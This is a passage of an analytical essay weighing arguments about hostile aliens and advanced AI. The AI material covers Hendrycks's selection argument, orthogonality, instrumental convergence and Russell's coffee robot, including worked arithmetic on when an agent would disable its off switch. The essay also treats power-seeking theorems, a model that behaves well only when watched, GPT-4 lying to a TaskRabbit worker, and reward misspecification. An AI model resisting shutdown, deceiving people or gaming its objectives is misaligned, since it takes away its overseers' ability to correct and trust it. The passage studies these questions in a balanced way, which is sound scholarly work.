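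Third parties make the calculation harder still. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) considers a civilization that has found a neighbor certain to attack it. In one three-round example, the civilization is alive at the start of 2.63 rounds on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so striking appears better by 0.722 rounds. However, a third party it hasn't noticed might punish it for striking, or might have destroyed the aggressor anyway. These possibilities could make striking worse than doing nothing by up to 0.9 rounds.

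Striking is therefore sure to be the better bet only if the chance that an unseen party acts is at most 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or 44.5 percent. Over 200 later rounds, this limit falls to 3.9 percent. Above the limit, striking may still be right, depending on what the civilization thinks the unseen parties would do. Dam's result doesn't settle whether to strike, but it does show that facts about the neighbor alone, the only facts used in the worked case above, can't justify a strike.

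In *The Dark Forest Hypothesis Is Absurd*, the economics writer Smith objects that powerful telescopes might find the civilizations that Liu assumes can hide. Smith also asks who could exterminate anyone if fear kept every civilization from building anything visible, including powerful spaceships. Korhonen argues that very old civilizations have had time to place automated weapons near most stars, and that they would have been foolish to wait until we had invented radio. Our survival is therefore some evidence that no hostile ancient civilization is nearby.

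A defender of the dark forest could answer that a single attacker is enough. In *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, Navarro and Pereau model a galaxy in which every civilization wants a dangerous planet destroyed but would prefer that another civilization do it. According to Dam's summary, as the number of civilizations grows, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − c/v, where c is the cost of attacking and v is the benefit. If the benefit is ten times the cost, the chance approaches 90 percent. But attacks in this model are anonymous, so attackers have no reason to fear retaliation. An attacker that could be traced would have much more to lose.

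### Selection among machines

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition could make AI systems selfish even though they have no hunting ancestors. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as individuals differ, their features pass from one generation to the next, and some features lead to more copies than others. AI systems seem to meet these conditions, because companies build different ones, copy features of those that succeed and abandon those that fail.

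Hendrycks imagines companies that give AI agents broad goals with limits such as "don't break the law." A less responsible company might instead tell its agent not to get caught. That agent has all the options of a law-abiding one and some extra, so it will tend to earn more, and competitors will have to imitate it or lose business. Companies will also remove human checks that slow their agents down. Agents that persuade people not to switch them off, or that make themselves essential to a power grid, will stay in use longer. Once AIs design their successors, a generation might last only minutes.

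A small advantage in copying would be enough for rule-breaking agents to become the majority. Suppose 1 percent of agents break rules when they can get away with it, and they leave 5 percent more copies per generation than the rest. They will be in the majority after about 95 generations. If people notice the rule-breaking and these agents leave 5 percent fewer copies instead, their share will fall below 0.01 percent in the same time. Selection is equally strong in both cases, but the result depends on which behavior gets agents copied.

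*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls any trait "selfish" if it expands AIs' influence at human expense. By this definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable systems is selfish, even if it only does what they ask. Hendrycks predicts that AIs will have little interest in human values, which is closer to indifference than to hostility, but he also expects them to seek power.

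Boudry and Friederich reply that evolutionary processes can resemble natural selection in the wild to different degrees. Wild animals inherit their traits from their parents and mostly vary by chance and in small steps. AI developers plan their changes, borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. They also choose which systems to keep. That makes AI development more like domestication, in which breeders can select for docility. Even fierce competition in the market need not produce ruthless AI systems if customers want obedient ones.

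This is the best objection to Hendrycks, because it shows that he can't infer selfishness from competition without saying what the competition rewards. But domestication doesn't guarantee gentleness either. People have bred dogs to fight, and Hendrycks expects militaries to be among the competitors.

In a 2026 paper, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raised another problem with comparing AI development to animal breeding. Farmers breed animals for traits such as their coats or milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. Developers breed AIs for intelligence, and human control depends on being more intelligent. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control, which shows that skill need not bring a desire to escape. But a chess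 program can't reason about people or computer networks, so getting better at chess doesn't give it any new way to escape. The example is therefore weak evidence about systems that can reason about both.

Breeders can also select only for traits they can see. Boudry points out that AI companies retrain their models when they find deceptive behavior, which should make it less common. But a model that behaved well whenever anyone was checking would survive this process. Retraining could even favor such models, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

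The two sides agree that AIs reproducing without human control would be dangerous, but disagree about how close this is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some research is moving towards it, and their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents write modified versions of themselves. Boudry replies that people still set the coding tests that decide which versions continue. He contrasts the machine with Tierra, a computer simulation in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without anyone choosing the winners. Parasites and deception evolved, though only inside the simulation.

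Boudry expects that if AIs did go feral, the result would be something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning for good. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. He admits one exception, the large animals that our ancestors hunted to extinction, but says that feral AIs would have to compete with tame ones. That competition would help protect humans only if the tame AIs were roughly as capable as the feral ones.

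A reader of Boudry's essay added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that humans bred. Feral AIs might likewise keep some habits from their training. But dogs take a year or more to produce a new generation, and a program that copied itself every few minutes could lose those habits much sooner.

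## The case that expected hostility is a projection of human traits

Boudry and Friederich see natural selection as a reason to fear aliens, but others use it to argue against fearing machines. If people desire power because of natural selection, a mind with a different history need not desire it, and someone who expects it to may be projecting a human trait onto it.

### Means without a motive

The psychologist Steven Pinker reconstructed the reasoning behind the fear of hostile machines in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). People are more intelligent than other animals and have domesticated or exterminated many of them. Technologically advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones. So a machine more intelligent than people would presumably do the same to us.

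Pinker thinks the expectation of hostility confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. People combine reasoning with a wish to dominate rivals and amass resources because they are products of natural selection, which is competitive. But Pinker attributes that wish to a circuit in the brain of one primate species, and he denies that any law requires every intelligent system to have it.

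The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar case that year in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal survive but don't give it a drive to dominate. Natural selection gave even the simplest animals a survival instinct. AI systems never went through that process, so Zador and LeCun conclude that an AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

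Zador and LeCun's most useful example is elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Males are presumably about as intelligent as females, so intelligence can't explain the difference. Zador and LeCun suggest that testosterone does. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. This is weaker evidence because it compares small differences within a single species, whose members all inherited much the same drives.

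The argument refutes the view that intelligence alone produces a wish to dominate. It leaves open whether a machine could get such a wish from another source, or do harm without one. Readers on the forum LessWrong raised the second possibility in a discussion of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. Pinker had mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", and they replied that he had overlooked instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means.

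Pinker also considers machines that do harm by accident. For example, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town to do so. He calls such scenarios self-refuting, because he thinks a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would not misunderstand its instructions so badly. In his view, intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends.

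This fits poorly with Pinker's main argument, which holds that beliefs and desires are separate. Knowing what people want is a belief, and caring about it is a desire, so a machine could know that nobody wanted the town flooded and flood it anyway.

### Pinker and LeCun since 2019

Neither man seems to have given up the central claim. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, stands by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". But according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, he admits he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect companies to release them so recklessly. He now takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

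Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger to whom he addressed the letter, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes one of the forecast's endings, in which an AI covers the prairies with factories and solar panels and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become "too much of an impediment". Whatever the odds of this scenario, the AI in it kills people because they are in the way, like the ants in Wells's novel, and doesn't need a lust for domination to do so.

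In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander responds to a different argument, Pinker's view that intelligence is a collection of tools for different problems and not a single quantity that rises from animals to people to superintelligence. Alexander answers that one general factor accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in AI systems' test scores. He adds that a cruise ship is bigger than a person, even though it may be unclear whether a short, fat person is bigger than a tall, thin one. This is a good reply about large differences in ability, but it doesn't address what a very capable machine would want.

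LeCun repeated the 2019 argument when he led AI research at Meta. In The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he observes that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. More recently he has emphasized design. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes him as wanting AI systems that "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", which must include limits to keep people safe. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the remaining risk to that of flying.

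The comparison with flying weakens the argument from evolution. Aircraft have no desire for power either, but they became safe because engineers spent decades learning from crashes. If AI needs the same kind of work, its lack of an evolutionary past is not enough to make it safe. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* makes a similar concession when it argues that "properly designed" systems need not develop ambitions of their own. The argument then depends on whether anyone knows how to design them properly.

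### Where else a drive could come from

Training might also have given machines something like our evolutionary history. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, Mounk and the writer Robert Wright discuss why training a language model resembles evolution as much as learning. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers in whatever direction improves its score, much as natural selection retains mutations that help an animal reproduce. The similarity is real, but it proves little about whether models would seek dominance. Male elephants fight because winning brings mates, so we would need to know whether anything in a model's training rewards a comparable victory.

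Human traits could also enter AI systems through their training data. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk mentions the worry that these systems could learn how to behave from stories about machines taking over. Kaplan, an AI expert and entrepreneur, believes that people fear extinction by AI mainly because of science fiction. Both could be right. People may have projected their own motives onto imaginary machines and then trained real ones partly on those stories, which could make the projection accurate.

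A third possibility is that a machine would work out for itself that it had to survive. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals would realize it must survive to achieve the goals we gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, replied that a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources. Her example shows that intelligent agents can pursue a goal within sensible limits, but people are restrained by many other wishes and habits that a machine may lack.

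The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks Hinton has the order backwards. A living cell has to take in matter and energy while keeping itself separate from its surroundings, and it dies if it fails. Things are therefore good or bad for the cell before it has any other goal. A language model's existence doesn't depend in this way on what it writes. Di Paolo imagines a robot whose skills fade when it doesn't use them and whose parts overheat when it does. Such a robot might really care about itself, but it would also be a poor servant. It might refuse to go to Mars, for example, because the trip was too risky, and tell the person asking to go instead.

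Di Paolo offers a plausible account of caring, but Hinton's argument doesn't require a machine to care. A chess program protects its queen without fear of losing it. An agent could likewise prevent people from switching it off as a step in a plan, and its lack of feeling would not make those people any better off.

The Quanta essay is more persuasive about how projection works. When GPT-4, an OpenAI model, couldn't solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, it asked a worker on the website Taskrabbit for help and pretended to have a vision impairment. Researchers had told it to hire a person, and had given it a Taskrabbit account, a false name and a credit card. When it lost track of the task, they reminded it that the worker could solve the puzzle. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told this story, and audiences take it as a machine scheming on its own initiative.

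So people supplied the goal and much of the plan, but apparently not the lie about bad eyesight. Quanta attributes that lie to the many online complaints about such puzzles from visually impaired people. Harari's listeners were wrong to see a will to manipulate, but the lie still deceived the worker, whatever went on inside the model.

### Aliens in our own image

Djorgovski finds the same habit in more than two thousand years of speculation about other worlds. According to Plutarch, the philosopher Anaxarchus told Alexander the Great that there were infinitely many worlds, and Alexander was dejected because he had not yet conquered even one. In 1835 the New York newspaper *The Sun* caused a sensation by reporting that astronomers had discovered furry people with bat wings on the Moon. Early in the twentieth century, Tesla, Edison and Marconi each thought they had received radio signals from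 Mars. The frequencies they listened to can't pass through the upper atmosphere, but radio was the newest technology on Earth, so it seemed natural that Martians would use it.

The hostile aliens of fiction follow this pattern. Djorgovski traces the killer in the *Alien* films directly back to a saber-toothed cat in a cave, and he suggests that Martians may so often be portrayed as aggressors because their planet is named after a god of war. He also doubts that an advanced civilization would spread through the galaxy as Europeans spread over the Earth.

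This explains why people expect invasion, but explaining where a belief came from does not show that it is false. A man who fears a dog because another dog bit him as a child may still be looking at a dangerous dog. The explanation can, however, give us a reason not to count invasion stories as evidence. Suppose we think there is a 20 percent chance that aliens would be hostile. If people would have written invasion stories whether or not aliens were hostile, the stories should neither raise nor lower that estimate.

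Arguments that do not rely on stories such as Wells's novels are unaffected. One example is Korhonen's calculation of the damage a fast spacecraft could do.

Several recent articles about AI overlook this. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* blames the industry for exploiting a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and says the real counter-argument concerns the industry's framing of the issue, not the numbers. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls the scenario a science-fiction trope, then proposes replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity", which it finds much more plausible, although rescue by a superior being is also an old story. It does list real uses, such as developing vaccines against new viruses.

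Djorgovski's own examples include kind aliens. Some believers in flying saucers see the visitors as angels who bring humanity great benefits. In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), aliens offer advanced technology but want something in return, and in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) an unseen intelligence advances human evolution and asks for nothing. If we distrust the image of the alien conqueror because it resembles Columbus, we should also distrust the image of the angelic benefactor, since it too comes from human culture.

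### One technological species

We know of only one species that builds radio telescopes, and a single case is weak evidence about how others behave. Suppose that some fraction of technological species attack outsiders, and that before looking at any of them we consider every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely. Our best estimate is then one half. After we learn that humans attack outsiders, the probability that the true fraction is below f becomes f^2, and our best estimate rises to two thirds. But the middle 95 percent of the probability still runs from about 0.16 to about 0.99, so attacks on outsiders could be fairly unusual or nearly universal among technological species.

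Even that calculation gives the human case too much weight, because it treats humans as a random draw. It also ignores that one case can't separate traits that occur together. Humans are technological, but they are also primates that live on land, form groups and compete for status. Our violence might be linked to any of these traits or to some combination of them. Zador and LeCun suggest that if we had descended from elephants or orangutans, we might have associated intelligence with cooperation. Studying humans in more detail would not show which traits our violence is linked to, but studying one unrelated technological species would teach us a great deal.

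Other intelligent animals help distinguish intelligence from dominance, though none has technology like ours. There are many AI systems, but language models trained on human writing are not independent cases.

The shortage of cases also undermines optimism, unless there is another reason to expect non-human minds to be peaceful. People often give two such reasons.

### Peaceful survivors

The astronomer Carl Sagan and others have argued that violent civilizations destroy themselves once they have powerful enough weapons, so those that last long enough for us to meet them must have learned to live in peace.

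The reasoning is sound, though limited. If there were equal numbers of quarrelsome and peaceful civilizations, and each century a quarrelsome one had a 1 percent chance of destroying itself and a peaceful one a 0.1 percent chance, the quarrelsome ones would make up about 29 percent of the survivors after 10,000 years and about 1 percent after 50,000. Any aliens we met would probably belong to a civilization much older than ours, so we would expect them to be peaceful.

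But this process removes only civilizations that are dangerous to themselves. We can add an equal number of a third kind, which are united at home, ruthless towards everyone else, and have the same 0.1 percent risk of self-destruction as the peaceful ones. After 50,000 years, these make up almost exactly half of the survivors. A group can be peaceful internally and violent towards outsiders, as Victorian Britain was. A civilization might even be peaceful at home because one faction conquered all the others.

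Retaliation would reduce the share of surviving civilizations that are ruthless, but how much depends on how often civilizations meet and how evenly matched they are. If the dark forest argument were right, trusting civilizations would die out instead.

Nobody knows how often civilizations destroy themselves, either. Humans have survived with nuclear weapons since 1945, but that is too short a time to establish a rate. The argument also doesn't apply to a new machine, because a new machine has no long history of survival.

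### Whether greater intelligence brings kindness

The other argument is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see that cruelty is wrong, or at least pointless. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh made a version of this argument in a 2026 newspaper column. He believes that people project human patterns of power and status onto AI, and that an intelligence far beyond ours might discover that domination is inefficient and self-defeating. In his experience, the most intelligent people tend to be among the kindest. He presents this outcome as a possibility and accepts that AI could also lead to catastrophe.

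His observation about intelligent people is hard to use as evidence. He says he isn't using the traditional definition of intelligence, and he associates high intelligence with seeing other people's perspectives and being averse to suffering. If these traits are part of intelligence, then intelligent people are kind partly by definition, and a brilliant but ruthless general is not a counterexample.

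The column also conflates two reasons for being peaceful. One is self-interest. Violence is often self-defeating because victims retaliate and dead people can't trade. That is a good reason for neighbors of similar strength to keep the peace, but it weakens as the gap in power grows, so it would matter least to the minds we fear most, those far more powerful than us. People clearing a forest, for example, rarely worry that the ants will retaliate.

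The second reason is moral. It assumes that there are moral truths to discover, that greater intelligence helps a mind discover them, and that the mind then acts on what it knows. Philosophers disagree about the first assumption. The second is reasonable if the first is true, since intelligence helps with most kinds of discovery.

The third is the most doubtful. People often believe that they ought to do something and don't do it. Philosophers called internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motive to avoid it, while externalists think a person could make that judgment and have no such motive. Even if the internalists are right, a stronger motive may outweigh this one. And a mind with no moral motives might predict our moral judgments perfectly without making any of its own, much as an atheist can know exactly which foods a religion forbids.

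If being smart is not the same as wanting something, as Pinker argues, then intelligence alone gives no reason to expect a machine to be either tyrannical or benevolent. Deutsch's universal explainers would likewise be capable of both good and evil.

### Care that someone has to build

In 2025 Hinton proposed that developers should try to give AI something like a maternal instinct. As Rafizadeh describes the idea, the AI would value human well-being as a mother values her child's, even when the child is far less capable than she is. Hinton thinks that an intelligent agent will work out for itself that it needs to survive, but that people will have to engineer its concern for them.

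The proposal at least addresses the right problem. A mother could easily overpower her baby but usually doesn't want to. Her restraint does not depend on a balance of power, so unlike restraint based on self-interest, it need not disappear as the gap in power widens.

But maternal care is also a product of natural selection, and it evolved in animals with hormones and young of their own. If the critics of projection are right that machines lack our drives because they lack our evolutionary history, then machines lack this drive too. Maternal care is also usually selective. A bear devoted to her cubs may be very dangerous to a hiker who comes between them, and an AI that cared for some people could similarly be a threat to others. Parents overrule their children for their own good, which is tolerable partly because children grow up and take charge of their own lives. Humans looked after by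 an AI might never catch up with it in this way.

Developers would also need a way to check that they had succeeded. A system that cared about people and one that had only learned to act as if it did might behave identically for as long as people could correct it.

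## The case that a mind could be dangerous without being hostile

Even if Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, a machine could still harm people who were using something it needed or were about to switch it off. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's well-known remark that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else.

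People who hold this view agree that we shouldn't project human motives onto machines. They add that a very capable mind could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to keep existing and gather resources.

### Almost any goal

*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), is the usual source for both claims. Bostrom begins by comparing the political thinker Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but their brains are nearly identical, and their minds are similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An artificial mind could be much less like either of theirs, and its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

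Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can search for the best plan whatever the plan is for, so a very intelligent mind could have counting grains of sand as its final goal. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

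Bostrom argues that a mind could be brilliant and still not see counting sand as pointless. He uses a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still plan his week very well. Similarly, even if every fully rational being had to care about morality, a machine could be very good at planning without being fully rational in that sense.

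The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022) that this defense relies on two senses of intelligence. The warning about AI is that machines will surpass us in general intelligence, which in people includes asking whether a goal is worth having. The orthogonality thesis concerns only the narrower skill of finding ways to achieve a goal. A machine with only that skill might not surpass us in everything, and one with general intelligence might reconsider its goals.

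Müller and Cannon are right that the argument must use "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. But Bostrom could use the narrow sense, skill at planning, because that skill might be enough to do great harm. Even a machine that could question its goal might examine it and still keep it, as people often do.

The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. It gives no reason to think that a machine whose goal is to count grains of sand is likely, and Gallow points out that a machine trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than any of countless other things. To predict danger without knowing a machine's goal, we need the claim that many different goals call for the same means.

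### The same few means

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives" to survive, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. He meant tendencies that would be present unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because nobody says that people have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing helps them pursue almost any other goal by keeping them out of trouble.

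A machine whose only goal is to count the sand on a beach would have a reason to stay on, even if it didn't value its own survival, because switching it off would leave sand uncounted. It would have a reason to keep its goal too, since the sand would also go uncounted if someone set it to counting shells instead. A better mind, better technology and more machines would all help it count faster. People would matter to it only because they control the switch and own the machines. Bostrom argues that a wide range of final goals would lead to these same subgoals, which is the instrumental convergence that Pinker's critics said he had overlooked.

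Bostrom thinks keeping its goal matters even more to a software agent than surviving, since an exact copy with the same goal could achieve it. He also describes cases where an agent would change its goals on purpose. For example, it might make itself value promise-keeping for its own sake so that others would trust it in a deal.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that once an agent drops a goal, it isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. This seems right about the agent after the change. Before the change, though, an agent that wants to count sand but expects to care about shells tomorrow can predict that the sand will go uncounted. Gallow, who is skeptical of most of Bostrom's list, finds that rational agents lean towards preserving their desires.

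### Fetching the coffee

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 Facebook discussion among AI researchers, which began when LeCun shared the article in which he and Zador compared intelligence to horns. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, but the robot has a button that would switch off the person. Russell pointed out that the best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, however unlikely the person is to interfere, even though nobody gave the robot any hatred or survival instinct.

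Russell gave no numbers, but we can calculate a milder version in which the button only disables the robot's off switch. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 5 percent chance that someone will switch the robot off before it delivers. The robot can expect 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. The designers could add a penalty of 0.1 for disabling the switch.

| Chance that someone switches the robot off | Leave the switch alone | Disable it, no penalty | Disable it, penalty of 0.1 |
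|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 20 percent | 0.80 | 1 | 0.90 |

With the penalty, the robot leaves the switch alone when the risk is 5 percent and disables it when the risk is 20 percent. In general, if p is the chance that someone switches it off, V is the value of the task and k is the penalty, the robot disables the switch when

p × V > k

LeCun replied that only a fantasy world would contain people clever enough to build superintelligent machines yet foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He compared the worry to worrying about cars without brakes. But a penalty k works as a safeguard only if it is larger than p × V in every situation the machine meets. For a task worth 10, a penalty of 0.1 stops working once p exceeds 1 percent.

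A huge penalty can stop the robot from doing its job. If k is 1,000 and the robot has a 0.2 percent chance of knocking the switch by accident on its way to the kitchen, its expected penalty for going is 2, while the coffee is worth only 1, so it never goes. The designers could penalize only deliberate interference, but then they would have to define deliberate interference, and do the same for everything else the robot should leave alone. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that there are too many such caveats to write each one into an objective.

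Russell proposed making the machine unsure what people want. Suppose a robot assigns a 90 percent chance that its owner wants coffee, in which case fetching it is worth 1, and a 10 percent chance that coffee would make the owner ill, in which case fetching it is worth −5. Disabling the off switch and fetching the coffee is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. If the owner would use the switch only in the bad case, and being switched off is worth 0, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch working. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain that the coffee is harmless, so the proposal depends on the machine staying suitably unsure.

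LeCun also replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself. That is true of an errand, but another participant had given the example of making as much money as possible on the stock market, which is never finished. LeCun wanted designers to be able to add new terms to the objective whenever a problem appeared. This is a sensible requirement, but an agent trying to preserve its goals would have a reason to resist such changes.

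Zador doubted that attacking people would be the best plan outside Russell's toy problem. People might retaliate, or build robots only to protect themselves. A robot powerful enough to ignore those risks would have countless gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Zador compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638. The risk of retaliation is a good reason for a weak machine not to attack people. But a robot with a force field around its off switch is still what Russell was worried about, because a machine that nobody can ever switch off is dangerous even if it hasn't hurt anyone yet.

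LeCun and Russell also disagreed about Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, which he thought showed that people correct bad objectives. Russell said it showed that a company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both were right, but the example doesn't show what would happen with a system that understood the correction and had a reason to prevent it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Bengio also worried that a greedy person could release a dangerous machine even if careful designers knew how to build a safe one.

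### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the AI researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that the participants had failed to debate how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system will learn to seek it. Turner, Smith and colleagues had worked on the first question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), where they proved theorems about agents that choose the best possible actions for whatever reward they have.

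Suppose, for example, that a machine can either shut down forever or enter a hallway with two rooms, A and B, and stay in one of them forever. It maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so only its final state matters. The three final states are worth 3, 2 and 1, in some order. Being off is worth 3 in two of the six possible orders, so the machine accepts shutdown in those two and avoids it in the other four. With 99 rooms, it would accept shutdown in only one of every hundred cases.

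Turner and colleagues proved this kind of result for a large class of environments. If one group of final states contains a copy of another, then among all the ways to shuffle a set of rewards across states, at least as many favor the larger group as favor the smaller one. They define power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. For example, if each room's value is random between 0 and 1, an agent with one room can expect 1/2, while an agent that can pick the better of two rooms can expect 2/3. By the same reasoning, most possible rewards for the video game Pac-Man would make it best to stay alive, even if they had nothing to do with the usual score.

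The theorems show that we can expect machines to avoid shutdown without projecting human instincts onto them, because the tendency comes from how the available choices are structured. But the proofs cover only optimal agents in finite environments that they can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They also conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet understand when seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone else.

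The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tests the reasoning by imagining that the off state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has four final states and the hallway still has two rooms, the best of the six is in Dreamland in two thirds of all shuffles. The same argument that implied most machines would avoid shutdown now implies that most would enter Dreamland.

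If that prediction is right, the danger is easy to fix. But I think most people would say it is wrong, presumably because a sensible machine would see that all the dream states amount to being off. In that case, counting states is a poor guide to what the machine will do. This objection doesn't refute the theorem, but it does refute the inference from the theorem to how real machines would behave.

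In Thorstad's other example, he could help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four options, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. Nobody would conclude that he was lucky to be law-abiding, because the values he acquired growing up weren't random. Developers don't choose an AI's rewards at random either, so the question for trained systems is how reliably training produces the goals that developers intend.

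Simple systems sometimes learn to do something other than what their designers intended. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top when it let go. It learned to stand the brick on end and let it fall. Russell imagines a far worse case, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumors so it can test its drugs.

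Thorstad doubts that systems trained on most of human knowledge would make mistakes on that scale. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give people tumors to speed up a cure, and it refused, citing sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand such instructions better than the chest-opening agent could, but weaker evidence about their motives, because a system can describe the right behavior without being disposed to follow it. Their behavior when they have tools and a task to finish is better evidence of their motives.

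### Worth having and worth pursuing

Even if power would help with almost any goal, it doesn't follow that an agent would pursue it. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't going to try to become one because he cares more about the time it would take. If Sia, his imaginary superintelligence, only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would delay the delivery.

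Thorstad adds that an argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Agents can want some power without going that far. Very few people who want more money also want to rule the world. Money would help Thorstad with many things, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

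To find out what rationality alone implies, Gallow supposes that Sia's desires are random. In a single choice between two acts with different consequences, infinitely many possible desires favor each. This shows little about convergence, since the point of gathering resources is to do better in later choices. In a series of choices, he finds that Sia leans towards acts that leave her more choices later, leave less to chance and preserve her desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources, and concludes that the case for catastrophe as the default outcome gets at best weak support.

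In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends more of Bostrom's claim. In his account, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about everything the other position would allow, plus something more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. Survival fits this pattern well because a surviving agent can either act or do nothing, whereas a destroyed agent can only do nothing.

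Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can then cover every case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at one sixth each. The table shows the expected value of each position for two agents that count a good outcome as 1 and a bad one as 0.

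| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes three of the four outcomes | 1 | 0.83 |
| Likes only one of the four | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the position that rules it out, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the position that makes it more likely. Neither position simply gives more power, so we can't predict which one an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

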